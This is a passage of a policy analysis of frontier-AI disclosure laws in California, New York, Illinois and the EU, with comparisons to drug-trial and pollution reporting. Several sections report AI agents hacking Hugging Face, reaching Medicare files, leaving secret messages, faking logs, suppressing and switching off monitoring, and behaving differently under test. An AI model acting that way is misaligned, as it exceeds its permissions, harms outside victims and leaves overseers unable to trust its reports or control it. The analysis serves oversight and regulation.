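- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
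- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. A test result does not count as an incident, however alarming. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals.

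Developers may redact the documents they publish under the act to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. METR gave a similar description of withheld evidence in a table for its report on Anthropic. The act did not require this, because developers do not have to publish an outside evaluator's report.

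The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. A half-truth can be misleading, but the ban applies only if it concerns one of these subjects. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was not directly about a weapon, an autonomous attack or an escape. To challenge it under SB 53, the state would have to show that it misled readers about one of those dangers or about the company's compliance with its framework.

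Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

### Protection for staff

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist.

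California protects an engineer who reports a dangerous model, even if she knows of no broken law, as long as her job involves such risks. If the company punishes her and she shows that her report was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. California's general whistleblower law still protects engineers in other jobs who report violations of the law.

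Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to each person who reports one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version set maximum fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

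The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the duties in California's law, including the transparency report, the ban on misleading statements and the redaction rule. It also requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach.

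New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The reports and the summaries of internal risk go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. A developer can use a different schedule for its summaries if the office agrees. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

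New York's office, unlike California's, can consider adding reporting or publication requirements, such as a requirement to report what happened after an incident, if it decides that this would improve safety and transparency. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

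### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that the law's main innovation is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027. They must also publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk and report incidents within 72 hours from that day, when the act takes effect, because it sets no later date for these duties. The framework becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028. The audit becomes compulsory on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever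 is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor must have or hire people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result.

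The developer must let the auditor see whatever is reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can forbid copies and notes. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and both can request access to the report, again with redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees all the evidence. A developer that skips the audit faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same maximums as in New York.

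Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims easier to verify. But the act only encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best disclosure practices (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the people who check AI systems. According to Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence,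 transparency and integrity. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they set their own date, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026).

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it the first framework of its kind in the country in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A registry does not by itself require any audits. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that a state law already requires. Under that definition, SB 53 would not create any covered audits, because it only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. California would therefore have rules for auditors before it required frontier developers to hire them, whereas Illinois created that requirement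 first.

### The EU AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act has no revenue test, and its computing threshold is a tenth of the American states'. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

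The Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

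Signatories of that chapter must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the EU market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they act in good faith and send an interim report on time. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how the model has been used, including in developing other models. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whereas the public reports that Reed and colleagues reviewed gave no sample questions.

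The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must protect any trade secrets in it. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports for the public only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Separately, the Act requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data.

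The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or examine its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information in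 response to a formal request.

### US federal law

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to require companies training models using more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In mid-September 2026, CNA reported that no broad federal law required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. A developer may still have a duty to disclose under laws written for other purposes:

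- *Securities law.* A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- *Data breaches.* All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as health care and finance.
- *Consumer protection.* The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI or conceals known weaknesses.

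None of these rules applies just because a model has a particular capability. The June 2026 executive order on testing does concern capabilities, but developers can decline to take part.

Members of Congress have proposed filling the gap. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions against harm. Neither proposal had become law when CNA reported on them, and in November *Trust but Verify* described the federal government as still working through the same questions California faced.

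Some federal politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, seeks to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a statute that overrides it. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after the order.

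SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

### A dangerous model that stays inside

Suppose a private company with revenue of $5 billion trains a model in California with 3 × 10^26 operations. Staff in California, New York and Chicago use it for programming. On 1 February 2028, a test shows that it can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. The company decides not to release the model but lets staff keep using it. Assume that the laws have not changed by then.

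The company does not have to tell the public anything. It has not deployed the model, so none of the states requires a transparency report, and a test result is not a critical safety incident. But the company must follow its own framework. If it committed there to tighten security or notify someone once a model reaches this level, it must do so or risk a fine.

California's Office of Emergency Services should get some information when the company's next summary of internal risk is due. If the company reports at the end of each quarter, that will be on 31 March, two months after the test. The summary might not be very informative, because the duty covers catastrophic risk from *internal use*. The company could reasonably conclude that its programmers are unlikely to make a weapon and focus on the chance that someone steals the model. New York's office and the Illinois agency would receive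 similar summaries.

The Illinois auditor could ask to see the test if it needed the result to check the company's compliance. The public would later get a redacted audit report, which might not mention the model.

A company that kept a model internal would probably not have to tell the EU about it. The EU's AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble also indicates that the duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the company used the model to run a service it sold in Europe, it might have to notify the Commission and send a model report. US federal law would not require a private company in this position to report the model.

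The company could decline to answer a journalist's questions about the model, but it could not say that none of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, because that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk. A member of its biosecurity team who had reasonable cause to think the danger was specific and substantial could report it to the California Attorney General.

The company's duties would change if the model deceived it or if it gave outsiders access. Suppose that on 1 March the model disabled its monitoring during ordinary work and lied about it, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company realised this the same day, it would have until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois and until 16 March to tell California. If it instead decided to let a few drug companies use the model, it would have to publish a transparency report, including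 a summary of the biological risk assessment, by the day they got access. It could redact the dangerous details if it described what it had removed. If any of the drug companies were in the EU, the developer would probably also have to send a model report to the AI Office.

If the company had made the same discovery in early December 2026, the summary to California would have been the only routine report it owed any of these governments.

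| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers using more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions |
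| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report by deployment | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report within 30 days | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the Emergency Management Agency | Full model report to the AI Office, normally by market release |
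| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties; describe it and keep the original for five years | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the originals | Almost none for the AI Office; wider removals in public summaries |
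| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents; Attorney General can sue | New state office; Attorney General can sue | Independent auditor every year; state agency; Attorney General can sue | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

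## What the laws miss and how far they can be enforced

To fine a company under a disclosure law, a state has to know that the law covers the company and that the company broke it. Both are hard to establish when the company uses a model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the first difficulty as circular. To show that a law applies, a regulator needs facts about a model's training compute, its abilities and how staff use it, but can demand them only once the law applies.

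### Knowing whom to ask

The problem is worst in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. Developers of very large models would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the act, and officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

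New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring large developers to register from January 2027. California has no register, but that matters little for a company like OpenAI, whose size nobody disputes. A register lists companies, not their models, so an official who reads it still won't know what to ask about.

Because of the revenue test, the laws' heavier duties also miss some of the companies most likely to keep everything in-house. A start-up that is funded by investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so unless an affiliate earns more than $500 million, it is not a "large" developer in any of the three states, however much computing it uses. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of internal risk.

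The European Commission made information requests in August 2026. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, which gives it a stronger tool than the states' summaries, but it still has to specify what information it wants. When a model stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see mainly the safety framework, a high-level description of procedures, because a developer has to provide the detailed model report only when it places a model on the market.

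### Terms that companies define for themselves

The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is in the laws' scope. California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its output.

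The scope of the EU's AI Act is uncertain for a different reason. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most models in serious internal use, because a company that builds a model into a working system for its own use has put it into service. But the preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes, and a model that writes the code for its successor could be either covered or exempt.

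The third gap in the laws concerns change over time. A public model is released in versions, but engineers can retrain an internal one every day and connect it to new tools. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose its framework defines any change below 5 per cent as minor, and each week's training lengthens the tasks a model can complete unaided by 3 per cent. No weekly change is large enough to disclose, but after 12 weeks a model that could complete 10-hour tasks can complete tasks of about 14 hours. A company could avoid this by measuring change from its last report instead of its last change to the model.

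California's quarterly summaries show some of this drift, though they give conclusions without the underlying test data. Officials can't tighten the law's definitions by themselves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules about the definitions, but the final act only lets the Department of Technology recommend that the legislature change them. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose.

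All three gaps remain in the current laws. Illinois has done the most to address one of them, the lack of independent checking, but its audits do not begin until 2028.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the new incident-reporting rules. On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

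Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the fourth, which has three conditions:

- *The model deceived its developer to get round its controls.* Arguable, since the agents bypassed their restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
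- *It did so outside a test designed to provoke this.* Probably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- *The episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.* The hardest to meet, because the attack caused little financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

New evidence on the first condition came out after the hearing. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. The office kept its position in a later statement to Mission Local, stressing that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The office may be right about the third condition. But officials had to judge whether the agents had deceived anyone before they had the facts that a mandatory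 report is supposed to supply. This is Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition.

They also doubt that a report would have helped much. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. A useful report would include how strong the test's barriers were, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs. METR and its partner Redwood Research could not provide all of this information. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

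OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### SB 53 in its first year

The public knows very little about what companies have filed under SB 53. The internal-risk summaries are confidential, and the state's first anonymised incident totals are due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

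The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, came out in November and is mostly a guide to decisions California still has to make. These include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and concedes that the state needs a stronger system for testing and assessment. The contributors' later jobs show how few people can do this work. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

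Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) rates the state's power to verify companies' claims lower than the Carnegie report does. The advocacy group found that the act provides no systematic way to check compliance, and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support the group's assessment.

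The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation in February. OpenAI had classed its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, which would break SB 53's rule that a company must follow its own framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

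An outsider can judge half of that answer by reading the framework, but the other half depends on OpenAI's own tests of its model. A company benefits in two ways from writing its framework loosely, because the wording gives it room to argue and SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time.

California did take OpenAI to court that year, over other events. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53.

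The state's investigation produced information that no disclosure law had. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up.

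OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet tested the state's claims, and 80 losses of control could range from trivial to grave.

The case shows that a state can break the circle that Kwon and Casper describe, but California's Attorney General had a reason to investigate because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. When a model harms nobody outside its developer, there is no outside victim to alert the state.

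### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI found out at some point in August, so between 44 and 74 of those days passed before it knew, and between 10 and 40 afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. The table shows when each duty would have required a report if it had covered the incident.

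| Duty | Latest date for a report | Recipient | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 16 August to 15 September | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not, for the same reasons as the Hugging Face attack |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 4 August to 3 September | State agencies | No; neither duty was in force, and both use California's definition |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August to 5 September | AI Office | Possibly |

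California's deadline could have fallen after Australia was told. The EU code is the most likely to have required earlier notice. OpenAI signed it, and Kwon and Casper read its duty to report incidents as covering a model's whole life, even if the company never releases the model. But the Commission might not treat a breach in Australia as its concern, and any report would have gone to the Commission rather than to Australia. The AI Act does let the Commission share confidential information with governments outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

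None of these duties required OpenAI to tell the victim. Australia's privacy law puts the duty to report a data breach mainly on the organisation that holds the data, and an agency cannot report a breach it has not noticed. US securities law would not have helped either, because OpenAI was a private company.

A law would have to require monitoring in order to shorten the first period. SB 53 requires it only indirectly, by holding a company to whatever monitoring it promised in its framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The outside investigators were unlikely to find the Medicare access, since it happened eight days before the period they were allowed to study.

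### Catching a false statement

A regulator can punish a false statement only after discovering that it is false. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents, the state would have had little reason to doubt that assurance.

Once a fine is large enough, the chance of being caught matters more than its size. Suppose a false statement is worth $10 million to a company with revenue of $5 billion, perhaps because it avoids delaying a launch. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would be $150 million, so a 7 per cent chance of being caught would be enough. In practice companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and a state can fine a company for several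 violations, but all of these depend on someone discovering the false statement.

To find out whether a developer has left incidents out of its reports, an inspector first needs access to its records. If one test run in 1,000 ends with an agent escaping its enclosure and the developer reports none, an inspector who reads 1,000 randomly chosen records has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one escape. Reading about 3,000 raises the chance to 95 per cent. The developer must let the inspector choose the records, because a sample picked by the developer would prove nothing. The records must also be complete. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An inspector would therefore want a second set of records that agents cannot alter, such as network logs on a separate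 system.

Enforcement is also limited by *staff*. Reviewing 3,000 records at ten minutes each would take one person about three months, by which time the next quarterly summary would be due. METR needed two and a half people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a proposed requirement for federal testing before release would bind developers only as far as the testing agency could keep up, because they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The agency would be CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. It has $10 million a year, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million.

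Inspectors also need to run their own tests, which can disprove a claim that a model lacks a capability more easily than they can confirm it. If a company claims that its model cannot design a working cyberattack, an inspector can disprove the claim by getting the model to do it once. If the inspector fails, the claim may be true, or the inspector may have chosen poor prompts. A regulator whose engineers are less skilled than the developer's will therefore tend to miss false reassurances. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers themselves have trouble verifying many properties of their models. A company can therefore make a false statement without lying, and no document in its files will show that the statement is false.

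### When the system knows more than its overseer

More access and staff may not be enough if models become much more capable than the people checking them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that secrecy about AI becomes a different kind of problem as this gap grows. He begins with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program predicts no better than untrained volunteers. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a court order to disclose it would largely solve that problem, because any statistician could then assess it.

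Frontier models are harder, because some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Even an inspector with all the weights and training records could not be sure how the model would act outside the tests. In the hardest case, which Rost calls self-referential, the AI system is part of the oversight, for example because it monitors other models or helps write the report that the regulator reads.

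Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing tools to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that public justification and people's ability to contest decisions suffered most consistently. But he made all the ratings himself, and the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest rules, so he can't tell whether capability or poor design caused the problems. Voluntary commitments are weak because companies made them voluntary, not because the models are capable. Most of the failures of 2026 have similarly ordinary causes. California's officials could learn that there had been 80 losses of control without understanding how OpenAI's agents reasoned, as long as they had the power to ask and a reason to use it.

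The argument is stronger for some claims than for others. "This model will not deceive its users" is a prediction about behaviour in untested situations, and it could be harder to check for a more capable model. Server records can help check a claim about a past event, such as "No agent left our network in June." KQED credits Hugging Face's staff with detecting the intrusion and shutting it down themselves, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. They did so using their own server records.

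## What disclosure duties achieved in other industries

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effects, but researchers have studied the effects of older disclosure duties in other industries. Medicine is the closest comparison, because drug companies also test their own products and choose which results to publish.

### Antidepressants in two sets of files

Outsiders can rarely measure selective publication, since they would need the results that a company left out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has those results for medicines sold in the United States, because a company seeking approval for a drug must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The company also submits its plans before the trials begin, so it cannot later hide a failed trial from the agency or change which outcome counts.

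A team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's files with medical journals in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials, or 51 per cent, to be positive. The journals had published only 51 of the trials, and 48 of those, or 94 per cent, appeared to be positive.

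The drugs worked better than placebos on average, even in the FDA's data, but their benefit looked 32 per cent larger in the journals. The exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 per cent for individual drugs. The team could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

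| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The share of negative trials published accurately rose from about a tenth to nearly half. The drugs' benefit was exaggerated by about 21 per cent, down from 32 per cent, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

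The rules changed between the two groups of trials. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them in advance, and in 2007 Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials. Turner and his co-authors think these changes played a major role in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to it anyway.

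In their list of the newer trials, all 22 with a registration number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one never did. The unregistered trials were probably older, so registration may not fully explain the difference.

Registration did not prevent misleading articles. One article combined two of the registered trials, both of which had failed, and reported a positive result. It got that result by departing from the original plan for handling data from patients who dropped out. Under the planned method, the combined result was not statistically significant. A developer could mislead readers in the same way by changing how a failed AI test is graded, and readers would need the original plan to notice.

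### A deadline that the regulator hardly enforced

The 2007 law also requires many trial sponsors to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year of measuring the last patient for the main outcome. Sponsors are the companies, universities and agencies that run trials. They disagreed about which trials the law covered, and the government's detailed rules took effect only in January 2017.

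*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial that was clearly due to report by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41 per cent) had met the deadline, and 64 per cent had reported, on time or late. Companies were much more likely than universities to report on time, and sponsors with many trials were far more likely to do so than those with few. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31 per cent.

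Reporting rose steeply as the deadline approached, so the deadline clearly had some effect. But the share of trials that complied had stopped rising by mid-2018. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, and DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion. They found no record of any fines, and the agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance.

Little has changed since. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 per cent of trials that were very likely covered still had no reported results, compared with 36 per cent in 2019. The agency used its own method to identify the trials, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines.

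The FDA sends a warning before it issues a formal notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the agency had sent 232 of these warnings in 13 years. Campaigners had wanted at least 250 a year, according to the FDA's reply to their petition (FDA, 2024).

The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, think most sponsors miss deadlines, lose staff or fail to make anyone responsible for reporting. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that many researchers do not know they have to report results. The poor record of government trials supports these explanations, since a public agency has no share price to protect. Results missing from the registry are also sometimes reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting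 of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 per cent had results in the registry, but researchers had reported results from 81 per cent somewhere within five years.

A disclosure law's scope matters as much as its enforcement. In October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials with overdue results on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, only four of these appeared to break US law. That figure is probably far too low, because a court had just extended the duty to older trials, but most of the failures to report were still legal. A frontier developer that keeps a model internal can sometimes withhold information legally too.

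Frontier developers are few, large and well staffed, like the drug companies that reported most reliably, so they would probably file most of their documents on time. Those documents could still omit the worst results. In medicine, the FDA can check for such omissions because it already has the file.

### Counting toxic releases

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law that required factories to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released each year, but set no limits on the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

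Reported releases of the chemicals originally covered by the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s, and supporters of disclosure have cited that fall ever since. There is good evidence that publishing the figures affected companies. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first published it. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported releases by more than others in their industries.

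It is harder to establish how much of the fall was real. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the law. During the same years, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act and the EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Companies could also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method could lower the reported figure without any change at the plant.

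The reporting threshold also made releases appear to fall more than they did. A plant that uses a listed chemical, for example as a cleaning solvent, reports only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds in a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds one year and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 3,800 and no longer has to report. Its releases have fallen by 200 pounds, but the public total falls by 4,000.

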